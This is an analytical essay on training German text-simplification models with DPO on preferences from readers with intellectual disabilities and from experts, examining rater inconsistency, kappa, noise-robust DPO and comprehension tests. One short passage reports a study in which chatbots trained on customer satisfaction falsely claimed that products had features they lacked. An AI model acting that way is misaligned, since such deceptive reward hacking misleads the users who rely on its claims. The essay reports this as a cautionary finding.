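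These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 42 repeated pairs. With that many pairs, a rater who chose at random would get a kappa between about −0.3 and 0.3 in 95% of cases. Only the most consistent target-group rater reaches the top of this range, while all four experts score above it.

Two of the five raters without a score could not attend the sessions with repeated pairs, and the researchers left the other three out of training. One of those three, ta06, had chosen the same side almost every time. The researchers say they did not invite everyone back partly because a rater had admitted struggling to understand the task.

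The experts' scores give little evidence that hiding the original text caused some of the inconsistency. The two experts who saw the original scored 0.755 and 0.376, and the two who did not scored 0.745 and 0.420. However, there were only two experts in each condition, and experts may cope better than other readers without the original.

Agreement between raters shows a similar gap. The researchers calculated alpha separately for the pairs that each model had written, using only pairs with at least four raters:

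| Model that wrote the pair | Alpha, target group | Alpha, experts |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo | 0.019 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.003 | 0.248 |
| LeoLM | −0.016 | 0.536 |

Agreement within the target group is at chance level throughout. The experts agreed with one another much more, but less than people applying a clear common standard would. Their agreement scores fall on either side of about 0.45, an estimate for OpenAI's labellers, who judged a far wider range of texts.

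Because the order was random, each group should have chosen the left-hand text about half the time. The experts chose it 47.44% of the time and the target group 36.65%. Each percentage is based on roughly 3,000 choices, so chance would rarely move it more than two points from 50%. The target group's tendency to choose the right-hand text is therefore real, and it remains even after the researchers removed ta06 and two others. Some of these choices must have depended on a text's position rather than its content. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the raters, the texts or the task were mainly responsible.

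### What the models learned from each group

For training, the researchers kept one judgement per pair from each group, so the target group's preference on any pair is one person's choice. They used about 2,400 pairs per group for training with DPO, about 300 to pick the best version of each model, and about 300 for the final test. Training three starting models separately on each group's preferences produced six main models.

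The researchers compared them with the versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, using three automatic scores. The Vienna formula, a readability measure for German non-fiction, looks only at the length of sentences and words:

score = 0.2744 × (percentage of words with many syllables) + 0.2656 × (average words per sentence) − 1.693

A score of 4 means a very simple text and 15 a very complex one. Shortening the average sentence by one word lowers the score by about 0.27, as does cutting the share of long words by one percentage point. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close a text is in meaning to a reference, here the professional's simplification. SARI checks whether a system kept, added and deleted the same words as the professional.

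| Starting model | Preference training | Vienna formula | BERTScore | SARI | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo | None | 6.5 | 0.905 | 46.2 | |
| | Target group | 6.2 | 0.785 | 44.4 | 0.52 |
| | Experts | 4.0 | 0.781 | 42.5 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 5.9 | 0.887 | 45.9 | |
| | Target group | 5.8 | 0.876 | 46.1 | 0.51 |
| | Experts | 4.7 | 0.844 | 46.5 | 0.61 |
| LeoLM | None | 6.2 | 0.905 | 44.6 | |
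| | Target group | 5.7 | 0.778 | 43.7 | 0.44 |
| | Experts | 4.8 | 0.834 | 44.9 | 0.61 |

With about 300 test pairs, a win rate can easily be off by five or six percentage points through chance. The experts' 0.61 is clearly above chance, but the target group's 0.52 and 0.51 are not. With a win rate of 0.44 in the target group, LeoLM seems to have moved slightly away from what these raters preferred.

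The researchers tested each model on its own group's choices, so the win rates do not show that the expert-trained models write better texts. No model can predict a choice that the rater would not repeat, so inconsistent answers lower the win rate both by giving the model less to learn and by making the test harder.

The readability scores are more informative, since they don't depend on any rater. All six models produced simpler text after training, but the change was much larger in the expert-trained ones. DiscoLeo's score fell by 2.5 points with expert training, roughly equivalent to cutting four words per sentence and reducing the share of long words by five percentage points. Training on the target group's choices lowered the three models' scores by only 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. Whatever question the experts were answering, they favoured short sentences and short words consistently enough for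 a model to learn the preference.

BERTScore fell in all six cases, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a loss of meaning. They may well be right, but each test sentence had only one reference, so a faithful simplification in different words would also score lower. The drop is more worrying for the target-trained models. DiscoLeo's BERTScore fell as much after training on the target group's choices as after training on the experts', but the target-trained version's text became hardly any simpler, while the expert-trained version's text did become simpler.

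### Keeping only the most consistent raters

The researchers then tried training on selected parts of the data. One selection kept only the raters who had been most consistent with themselves, and another kept those who agreed most with the rest of their group. Each used four target-group raters or two experts. The win rates were as follows:

| Starting model | Group | All raters | Most self-consistent | Highest agreement with group |
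|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo | Target group | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | Target group | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| LeoLM | Target group | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| DiscoLeo | Experts | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 | Experts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LeoLM | Experts | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The largest gain in the study was in the target group, where LeoLM's win rate rose by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1's rose by nearly ten, while DiscoLeo's fell by one. Selecting instead for pairs with equal information, or for pairs written by the model being trained, raised some win rates and lowered others. Gao and colleagues conclude that consistent raters matter more than these properties of the pairs, for both the target group and experts.

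That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers changed the test data along with the training data, so a model trained on the four most consistent raters was also tested only on pairs from those four. More predictable raters make the test easier, so the win rate could rise without the model having learned more. The smaller test sets also make the results less precise. With 100 pairs, for example, chance could move a win rate by almost ten points in either direction.

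Even the four most consistent target-group raters had low kappas (0.300, 0.168, 0.155 and 0.065), and the last is indistinguishable from guessing. A developer who adopted this filter would also discard the other eight raters' choices and train a model for people with intellectual disabilities on those of four people.

### Whether experts can stand in for the target group

Experts are easier to recruit, but models trained on their choices learned almost nothing that helped to predict the choices of the four most consistent target-group raters. When the researchers tested these models on pairs those raters had judged, win rates hovered around 50% throughout training, and the average margin between preferred and rejected texts stayed close to zero.

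Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that expert preferences generalise poorly to the target group. If so, it is the best evidence in the study against replacing readers with experts. But the win rate would also be near 50% if the readers' recorded choices were mostly noise, even if the experts knew the readers' needs perfectly. Llama 3.1 and LeoLM reached 0.61 and 0.58 on the same four people's choices after training on them, which hints that the choices were not all noise. The comparison is loose, since those figures come from a different, small set of pairs.

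A simpler measure, how often a reader and an expert chose the same text, would have helped here. Both groups judged all 3,009 pairs, but the researchers calculated agreement only within each group. The data are public, so someone else could still calculate agreement between them, although inconsistent readers would pull this figure towards 50% as well.

### Whether the raters liked the results

A win rate concerns texts that already exist, so the researchers also asked people to judge what the trained models wrote. Each of the six preference-trained models and its counterpart with only supervised fine-tuning produced five simplifications of each test sentence. One of the pair creators then assembled 50 pairs per model, each with one text from before preference training and one from after it, keeping only sentences that gave an acceptable pair for all six models. This made the comparison between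 models fair, but the raters did not see any outputs bad enough to be rejected, which a real user would encounter.

All four experts took part, along with the four most consistent target-group raters. The table gives the share of pairs in which each person preferred the text from after preference training:

| Starting model | ta04 | ta05 | ta10 | ta12 | | ea01 | ea02 | ea03 | ea04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
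| DiscoLeo | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.46 | | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LeoLM | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 | | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The two halves of the table concern different texts. Readers judged only the target-trained models and experts judged only the expert-trained ones.

For each model, the researchers took the majority choice on each pair, broke ties at random, and tested whether the group favoured the new text more often than expected by chance. No target-trained model passed this test. Among the expert-trained models, DiscoLeo passed, and LeoLM passed only when the researchers excluded ea02, whom they considered an outlier.

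Fifty pairs is a small number for such a test. A model needed a majority on at least 32 of them to pass. If a group preferred the new texts 60% of the time, the model would pass only about once in three attempts. The test could easily have missed a modest improvement in any of these models.

The four readers in the target group, however, chose the new text in 262 of 600 judgements, or 44%, which does not look much like an unnoticed improvement. The test could not flag a preference for the older texts because it looked only for improvement. If every choice had been an independent coin toss, a total that low would be rare. The choices weren't fully independent, since four people judged the same pairs, but training on the group's preferences probably made the texts slightly worse for these readers. The low total also suggests that their choices contained some information, because people who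 click at random have no reason to favour the older texts.

One possible explanation is that much of the training data came from eight other people, all of whom were less consistent. Gao and colleagues point this out and suggest that models trained on a different selection of raters might have done better, but they did not test any such model on people.

Reporting results without ea02 is an odd way to remove noise, because this expert had the highest within-rater consistency in the study. The finding for LeoLM also depends on leaving ea02 out. ea02 preferred the older texts for all three models, choosing the new ones in only 40% of cases overall, and was one of only two experts who could see the original sentence. A rater who can see the original can object when a text has become simpler by dropping something, and all the expert-trained models had lower BERTScores than before. That may be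 why ea02 preferred the older texts, but ea04 also saw the originals and mostly liked the new texts. With two people, we cannot tell whether seeing the original made the difference or ea02 simply has other tastes.

The experts' favourite model, the expert-trained DiscoLeo, had the lowest SARI of all nine versions and the second-lowest BERTScore, but it wrote the simplest text by the Vienna formula. Choosing a model by its closeness to the professional simplifications would therefore have ruled out the one the experts liked best.

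### The comparison that is missing

The study does not show whose feedback produces better texts for people with intellectual disabilities, because the target group never judged the output of an expert-trained model. They might have liked the shorter sentences of the expert-trained models, found them choppy or confusing, or had no stable preference. Showing the same readers pairs of texts, one from a target-trained model and one from an expert-trained model, would have tested this directly.

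Without that comparison, the results are compatible with quite different policies. One developer might conclude that experts should do the rating, because they were the only group who saw an improvement in a model trained on their own choices. Another could object that the experts were approving their own taste, and that the study doesn't connect that taste to what readers need. The data can't settle this disagreement, because nobody tested whether the readers had understood the texts.

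The study is also narrow in its participants and texts. The raters with intellectual disabilities all came through one Austrian partner organisation, and none had a severe disability. They read isolated news sentences, without an article to explain who a politician was or why he mattered. Someone reading a letter about her own benefits has more context and more reason to care which version she gets.

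In *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German*, Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, assessed two finished systems, capito.ai and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with end users, Easy Language experts and post-editors, who correct a machine's draft. The end users included people with and without cognitive impairments, according to a co-author's note, *Two papers on text simplification accepted at LREC 2026* (2026). The post-editors worked about 30% more productively than when they simplified texts entirely by hand. The experts' ratings were favourable, but readers' comprehension improved only with GPT-4o's simplifications. Carrer and colleagues found substantial differences between the groups in how they perceived and understood the texts, which is a reason not to substitute one group's judgements for another's. They did not train models on anyone's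 preferences, however, so their study does not fill the gap either.

### The call for participation

Gao and colleagues conclude that personalisation with DPO can succeed for individuals and for groups. They also write that their findings underscore the need for people with intellectual disabilities to help design such systems as "active co-creators" and not merely as users or evaluators.

The evidence for the first of these claims comes almost entirely from the experts. This version of personalisation did not work for the people the project set out to serve. In the final test, only one target-group rater, ta10, chose the new texts more than half the time (76 of 150 cases).

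The case for participation doesn't depend on that result, and the disability convention supports it more strongly than any win rate could. But the claim that participation makes models better for these readers needs evidence, and here it did not. Expert-trained models failed to predict readers' choices, which at most suggests that experts may be missing something.

The study did not test co-creation, either. As the preprint describes it, the target group chose between pairs of texts and later judged the results. A simplification expert helped to write the prompts, computational linguists picked the texts, and the researchers decided to ask for a choice between two sentences. If consulted early on, some of the readers might have said that the two texts were often too alike to choose between, or that they would rather mark the word they didn't understand. Gao and colleagues now recommend better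 ways to elicit preferences, including formats that demand less of the rater. People with intellectual disabilities could help to design these before anyone collects another 3,000 preferences.

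## What inconsistent answers mean, and what they do to training

In the German study, the target group chose the same text again on about 53% of repeated pairs and the experts on about 79%, judging by their mean kappas of 0.07 and 0.57. The target group's lower figure could mean that its members had no preferences to report, or that they had preferences the task failed to pick up. A developer would need to respond differently in each case.

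### Why a rater changes her answer

A reader may like both versions equally, and if the screen has no "no difference" button, she has to pick one anyway. She may form a preference on the spot, noticing one day that Text A is shorter and the next that Text B explains a difficult word. She may tend to click the text on one side, or misread one of the texts. The task may also be unclear, for example if she has to say which text she understands better when she understands both or neither.

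A developer can separate some of these explanations by checking what happens when the two texts change places:

| Explanation | Same text chosen again, sides unchanged | Same text chosen again, sides swapped | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm preference | Nearly always | Nearly always | |
| No preference, random click | About half the time | About half the time | Add a "no difference" button |
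| Always clicks one side | Always | Never | |
| Preference formed on the spot | More than half the time | More than half the time | Ask about one quality at a time |
| Misreading | Depends on whether she misreads the same way twice | The same | Ask what the text means |
| Unclear task | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Reword the question |

The German software shuffled the sides each time it showed a pair, so some repeated pairs must have kept their order and others must have switched. Comparing the two sets would help show how much of the inconsistency came from people favouring one side. The explanations can also combine, since someone with no preference between the two answers may fall back on a favourite side.

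The experts' results rule out the simplest explanation, that the two versions were indistinguishable. But the versions may have differed mainly in ways that specialists notice and that didn't affect how well readers understood them.

### Inconsistency among other raters

People without intellectual disabilities change their answers too. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have worked hard on combining raters' answers but have rarely checked whether those answers are preferences. It distinguishes four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers because the task demands it. A constructed preference is one a person forms when asked, based on whatever stands out at the time. A measurement artifact reflects a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or a text the rater didn't read. A genuine preference is a real attitude,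 though it may be unsettled.

In 1964, the political scientist Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests for most of these. Repeating an identical item can expose non-attitudes, rewording it can expose constructed preferences, and reversing the order can expose careless answers. These tests won't detect raters who interpret the question differently from one another but each apply their own interpretation consistently, as readers and experts may have done with the German button.

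Researchers looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, they found 683 cases of one person rating two very similar items. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. But in 71 of the 136, the prompts or the answers were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason for the difference. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were all the same. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

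Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depended heavily on their own view of the content. When they couldn't think of a plausible preference about a greeting, they called the conflicting scores a non-attitude, although a slip on the scale would produce the same scores. They acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how common such answers are, because they selected only cases with conflicting scores.

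PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues used this dataset to compare how 100 people rated seven pairs of similar requests. Three of the pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words, yet in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings of such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

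They then tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change the overall verdicts, and report that the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this test, counting a rater as inconsistent if her scores varied a lot between prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of her own scores. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They compared draws from all the raters with draws from the more consistent half.

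I would be cautious about the 18.6%. 

This measure would count a careful rater as inconsistent for scoring mild requests lower than serious ones on the same theme. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The measure may partly explain this, because someone who scores nearly everything on a theme as harmful has little room to vary. It is also unclear which flipped prompts the published percentage counts. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The percentage would fit either 17 prompts out of about 91 or all 28 out of about 150. If the second reading is right, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11% of prompts.

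Even so, the test shows that filtering can change the preferences in a dataset as well as the amount of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtered data would train a better reward model.

### How people with intellectual disabilities answer questions

Psychologists have studied inconsistent answers for decades, mostly in interviews about services and quality of life. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, a review of questionnaires, describes several common biases. Acquiescence is a tendency to say yes whatever the question, naysaying is a tendency to say no, and recency bias is a tendency to pick the last option. Poor short-term memory may contribute, because a person has to remember the question while working out an answer.

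*Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation* (Rubin, 1995) tested how much the form of a question affects the answer. The title uses the standard term of its time. Rubin asked 115 adults how satisfied they were with things most people like, such as home and friends, and things most people dislike, such as prison and pain. The questions were yes-no, either-or or multiple-choice, with or without drawings of happy and sad faces.

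The form of the question made a very large difference. Only 15% of participants never contradicted themselves across three pairs of yes-no questions designed to detect automatic yeses and noes. Half showed an echo effect on either-or and multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice format with five faces gave the most accurate answers and the highest response rate. One either-or wording, "usually satisfied or usually dissatisfied", produced no recency effect.

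Acquiescence probably has little effect on a choice between two texts, because there is no "yes" to click. Recency is a more likely problem, since someone reading from left to right finishes with the right-hand text, which the German target group chose 63% of the time. Similarly, participants in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer’s disease and Lewy body dementia* often picked the option they had heard last, and they hesitated more as the interviews went on.

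Some people dispute that these biases belong to the person. *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) discusses an interview analysed by Mark Rapley, in which a woman called Anne answers "no" to a survey question. The interviewer needs one of the survey's standard answers, so suggests "never", then "sometimes", then "usually". Anne changes her answer only after the third attempt. The change makes her look suggestible, but she may simply have worked out that her first answer was not the kind the interviewer wanted. A reader shown the same two texts again might also change her answer, if she recognises them and concludes that she got it wrong the first time.

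If the task is partly to blame, changing it should help, and some evidence suggests it does. In *Does adapting a self report instrument*, researchers used feedback from people with intellectual disabilities to rewrite the instructions and some items of a questionnaire on everyday skills. Participants understood the new version better, and their answers came closer to their carers'. In *Self-reported measures in health research for people with intellectual disabilities*, Vlot-Van Anrooij, Tobi and colleagues (2018) worked with people with intellectual disabilities to adjust health scales. They concluded that the new scales might be reliable but less precise.

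There is less evidence for choosing a particular adaptation. Reviewers writing for the Society of Clinical Psychology looked at 25 years of recommendations and found that few were well researched and that the evidence for most was inconclusive. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reports the general finding that people are more likely to give a biased answer when a question is more demanding. Comparing two texts is fairly demanding, since the reader has to understand both and remember the first while reading the second. Showing one text at a time with a row of faces might be easier, but Rubin's participants rated their satisfaction with familiar things, so someone would have to test the format on sentences.

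### What noise does to the data

Some simple mathematics shows how much inconsistency costs, whatever its cause. Suppose a reader has a fixed preference on every pair but clicks the wrong text with probability e, independently each time. She repeats her choice if she is right both times or wrong both times:

P(same choice) = (1 − e)² + e²

If she would choose each option about half the time overall, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa becomes

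kappa = [(1 − e)² + e² − 0.5] / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

A kappa of 0.07 therefore corresponds to an error rate e of about 37%, and a kappa of 0.57 to one of about 12%. Even a model that knew her preferences perfectly would match her recorded choices only when she clicked correctly, so its win rate could not exceed 1 − e.

That limit assumes she is equally error-prone on every pair. She might instead have a firm preference on a few pairs and click at random on the rest. With a kappa of 0.07, she would then have a firm preference on 7% of pairs, and the best possible win rate would be 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.535.

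| | Target group | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Error rate, if equal on all pairs | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Best win rate, if errors are equally likely on all pairs | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Best win rate, if some pairs are firm and the rest random | 0.535 | 0.785 |

A model trained on a whole group's choices has a further limit, because it has to make one prediction for raters who may disagree. By similar reasoning, its win rate cannot exceed about 0.5 + √alpha / 2. This limit is about 0.52 for the target group, whose three alphas average roughly zero, and about 0.80 for the experts, whose alphas average 0.37. The target-trained models, two of which had win rates of 0.52 and 0.51, may therefore have learned almost everything a single model could learn from those choices, while the expert-trained models, at 0.61, still had room to improve. However, the alphas come from few shared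 pairs, and a true value of only 0.05 would raise the target group's limit to 0.61.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a habit of picking one side could explain. If readers had clicked the right-hand text out of habit on 27% of pairs and followed a real preference on the rest, they would have chosen the left-hand text 36.5% of the time, about what Gao and colleagues observed. Half of the habitual clicks would land on the preferred text by chance, so the error rate would be only 13% and kappa would be about 0.54. Something else must have lowered kappa to 0.07, unless some readers favoured the left and others the right, so that their habits partly cancelled out in the average.

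### How many more labels

Noise makes it harder to learn a general tendency. Suppose readers truly prefer the shorter text on 60% of pairs. An expert-like rater with an error rate of 12% will pick the shorter one 57.5% of the time, and a rater with an error rate of 37% will pick it 52.6% of the time. If e is the error rate, the lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is the square root of kappa. Since random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed to detect the preference grows as 1/kappa.

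In this example, the tendency is two standard errors above chance after about 170 labels from the first rater, but only after about 1,420 from the second. The ratio is close to 0.57 / 0.07, or roughly eight, so the target group's 2,400 or so training choices would carry about as much information as 300 from experts.

Readers' time is better spent judging new pairs than judging the same ones again. A reader with an error rate of 37% would have to judge a pair 19 times, without remembering her earlier answers, for her majority choice to be as reliable as a single judgment by an expert.

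The estimate of eight is very uncertain. With about 42 repeated pairs for each of ten readers, the group's mean kappa could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.16. At the top of that range, the target group would need about three and a half times as many labels as the experts, and at zero no number of labels would be enough. The calculation also assumes that errors are random and that readers share the tendency in question. As with majority votes, adding more labels does not correct a mistake that readers share.

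### Versions of DPO that allow for noise

Ordinary DPO treats each recorded choice as correct. Its loss keeps falling as the margin between the two texts grows, however large the margin already is. With one choice per pair, a large model can memorise accidental clicks. Gao and colleagues mention this tendency to overfit noisy preferences, and suggest that methods without an explicit reward model may suit data like the target group's poorly.

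One variant, conservative DPO, assumes that a known share ε of the labels are wrong. If m is the margin in favour of the text the rater chose, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) · log sigmoid(m) − ε · log sigmoid(−m)

The second term penalises overconfidence. The loss is smallest when sigmoid(m) = 1 − ε, so increasing the margin m beyond that point raises the loss. The best margin is 0.54 for an error rate of 37% and 1.97 for 12%. With β at 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two texts would have to shift apart by about 5 and 20 respectively to reach these margins.

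Another variant, often called robust DPO, tries to cancel the noise:

loss = [−(1 − ε) · log sigmoid(m) + ε · log sigmoid(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, this loss equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on error-free labels. But its denominator, 1 − 2ε, is about 0.26 at an error rate of 37%, so each label, right or wrong, has nearly four times as much effect on the model at the start of training. The correction removes a bias but adds no information, and the target group would still need about eight times as many labels.

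Both variants need a value for ε, and the repeated pairs give only a rough estimate. If a developer sets it at 37% when the readers are clicking at random, robust DPO will amplify noise. A developer could estimate a separate ε for each rater, but each estimate would rest on even less data.

Noise may not be the right description, either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer model could give each rater or item its own parameters, but object that this would treat an answer with no information in it as the same kind of thing as one that depends on the wording. Their objection seems right for deciding what to do next. A better noise model can make use of occasional slips, but it can't reveal that a developer should add a "no difference" button.

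### Whether to drop inconsistent raters

Removing the least consistent raters is simpler, and two of the three target-trained models in the German study had higher win rates afterward. But it may remove the people the developer set out to hear.

The evidence supports this worry. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* summarises earlier studies which found that people with lower cognitive ability more often agree regardless of content, give conflicting answers to similar questions and answer at random. Filtering for consistency therefore partly selects for cognitive ability. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in their data, but they do not list disability among the predictors.

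A large survey suggests who would be lost. Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research* reproduces the abstract of a 2015 analysis of interviews with 11,391 adults who used services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Only 62.1% answered the questions and, in the interviewers' judgement, understood them and responded consistently. People with milder disabilities and those who communicated mainly by speech were more likely to give a usable response. Feedback only from people who can give usable responses would reveal little about what the others need.

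However, keeping everyone's clicks does not give everyone a say in how the model behaves. A reader who clicks at random pushes the model in no particular direction, and a company that counts her as a participant may give the impression that she had some influence. Giving her a task she can do would serve her better.

Dropping raters who are inconsistent but not random can waste information. Suppose all raters share the same underlying preferences. Adding one person's unweighted choices to a large pool then helps as long as her kappa is more than about a quarter of the pool's. In a pool with a kappa of 0.2, a rater at 0.07 would be worth keeping. With suitable weights, any rater who does better than chance adds information.

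It is harder to tell which readers are better than chance. If all ten German readers had the same true kappa of 0.07, the highest score would still be about 0.31 on average, by luck alone. The highest actual score was 0.300, and the ten scores were no more spread out than expected by chance. So there is little evidence that the four "most consistent" readers were more consistent than the rest. Some may have been, but 42 pairs are too few to show it. Telling a kappa of 0.07 from zero would take nearly 800 repeated pairs per person.

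Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater for a basic check. That is too few for choices between two texts, since someone clicking at random could easily get a kappa of 0.4 on 20 pairs. Their advice to offer an "unsure" option, and not to penalise people for using it, seems more useful here because it lets a developer discard individual answers without excluding the people who gave them.

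### Raters who are consistent and wrong

A perfect kappa would show only that a rater applies some rule consistently. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two texts a particular reader understands better. An expert always chooses the one with shorter sentences, so her kappa is 1. If that text is easier for this reader in 60% of pairs, the expert is right 60% of the time, and ten colleagues using the same rule would do no better. The reader, with a kappa of 0.07, would be right about 63% of the time if her underlying preference tracks what she understands and her errors are random. Collecting more answers would average out the reader's errors but not the expert's, which come from her rule.

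Developers can also make raters more consistent by training them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Training people to judge the routes by a particular formula brought their choices closer to it, and in some settings so did changing only the question. Participants trained on one of the formulas did not conform to it in a new setting, possibly because the task was too tiring. Such training makes sense if a developer wants raters to apply the company's own standards, but if the aim is to find out what readers understand, it could replace the evidence with the developer's own assumptions.

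Readers can also be consistently wrong. In the example of the closed office, someone might believe that "until further notice" means "for a few days". She would find the shorter text clear and choose it every time, then travel the following week to an office that was still closed.

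## Testing what readers understand instead of asking what they prefer

Asking "Do we know when the office will open again?" could show that a reader has misunderstood "until further notice", which a choice between two texts can't show. If a simplified text is meant to help people understand, a developer could ask questions like this instead of collecting preferences.

Training on preferences can also make misunderstanding worse. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on the judgements that simulated customers made straight after a conversation. As training went on, the customers became more satisfied, but the real value they got from their purchases fell. One model claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. A simplification model could similarly learn to leave out awkward conditions if texts feel easier without them.

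### Four measures and two groups of readers

In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of measuring how hard a text is. They recruited 18 people from an Austrian educational programme for people with intellectual disabilities and a control group of 18 people without such disabilities, mostly current or former students. Everyone read twelve German texts of 100 to 600 words on a tablet. Each text had an original version, one simplified by a professional to level A2 and one simplified by a machine. Nobody read two versions of the same text, because they could have carried answers over from one to the other.

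After each text, the reader rated its difficulty on a five-point scale with coloured faces. The text then reappeared with four multiple-choice questions, one about the main topic and three about details. Each question had four possible answers. The app also recorded reading speed and the time spent on each question.

The target group answered 47.5% of the questions correctly and the control group 92.8%. Someone guessing would get 25% right, so if readers either knew an answer or guessed, the target group knew about 30% of the answers.

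To compare the versions, the researchers used a Rasch model, which works much like the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(correct) = sigmoid(constant + reader's ability − question's difficulty − version's difficulty)

This separates the effect of the version from the effects of a weak reader or a hard question. The researchers used similar models for the other measures, with these results:

| Measure | Target group | Control group |
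|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Originals hardest, professional versions easiest, but small differences | Professional versions clearly easiest, machine versions slightly harder than originals |
| Difficulty ratings | Machine versions slightly easier than originals, professional versions not clearly easier | Professional versions clearly easiest, machine versions no easier than originals |
| Time per question | Slightly shorter with professional versions | Shorter with professional versions, longest with machine versions |
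| Reading speed | Originals fastest | Machine versions slowest |

In the control group, a professional simplification multiplied the odds of a correct answer by somewhere between 1.2 and 5. The target group's results are much less certain. Its 18 members gave at most 288 answers per version, so chance alone could easily shift the difference between two versions by eight percentage points.

Reading speed was a poor guide to difficulty. The target group averaged 203 words per minute, faster than the control group's 168, but some of its members had recorded speeds of thousands of words per minute and had evidently skimmed or skipped the text. They went through the originals fastest, probably because they gave up on them sooner.

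### Why the questions worked better than the ratings

Säuberli and colleagues assumed that the professional versions were easier than the originals and checked which measures could detect the difference. In the target group, correct answers detected it best and difficulty ratings worst.

They suggest two reasons. The group's members differed widely in cognitive skills, and nobody had told them what "difficult" should mean on the scale, so one reader's "easy" could be another's "very difficult". Some readers also stopped reading. A person who hasn't read a text can still rate it by tapping a face, and that rating looks like any other. If she guesses at four-option questions, however, she will get about a quarter of them right, so her score shows that she did not understand the text.

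Part of the advantage may come from having more data. Each reader answered 48 questions but gave only 12 ratings, and four times as many observations can halve the random error. The comparison is also slightly circular. A measure counts as good when it favours the professionals' texts, so the comparison can't provide independent evidence that those texts are better. If the target group found them no easier to read, ratings that accurately reflected this would have been judged a poor measure.

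The scoring also does not penalize the system for leaving out information. The machine versions did not contain the answers to nine of the 48 questions. The researchers dropped these questions for the machine versions, because otherwise the system would have gained credit for its omissions whenever readers correctly chose "Information does not appear in the text". This fairly measures how readable the remaining sentences are, but a score used for training should count the omissions as failures, because they let down readers who need the missing information.

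### Where readers, experts and post-editors disagreed

*Towards Holistic Human Evaluation of Automatic Text Simplification* (Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, asked professionals to judge the same system. Four translators each simplified two texts from scratch and corrected the machine's drafts of two others. The average times were almost the same, at 21 minutes 15 seconds from scratch and 22 minutes 14 seconds with a draft. But the translators felt less productive with a draft, rating themselves 3.00 out of 5, against 4.25 when working from scratch. They said they had to compare the draft painstakingly with the source.

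Four experts in Easy Language then scored different versions of eight texts, without knowing how anyone had produced them. The averages, out of 5, were as follows:

| Version | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing professional simplification | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Machine simplification | 3.38 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| New simplification from scratch | 4.38 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
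| Corrected machine draft | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.50 |

On the simplicity scale, 3 meant "equally difficult" and 4 meant "easier", so the experts thought the system had made the texts only a little easier. Carrer and colleagues concluded that it was not ready for use, even with a human editor.

The readers with intellectual disabilities rated the machine's texts most favourably. They found them easier than the originals, although their answers did not clearly show that they had understood more. The control group saw no improvement. The experts could see what was missing because they had the original beside them, and one described a text as at most "a shortened version of the original". A model trained on the target group's ratings might therefore have learned to write like this machine.

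The experts also disagreed on some points. One called a professional's simplification "much easier to understand for the target group", but in other comments, experts complained that such texts were not in Easy Language at all. Carrer and colleagues recommend telling experts which rulebook to apply and asking them which rules a text breaks.

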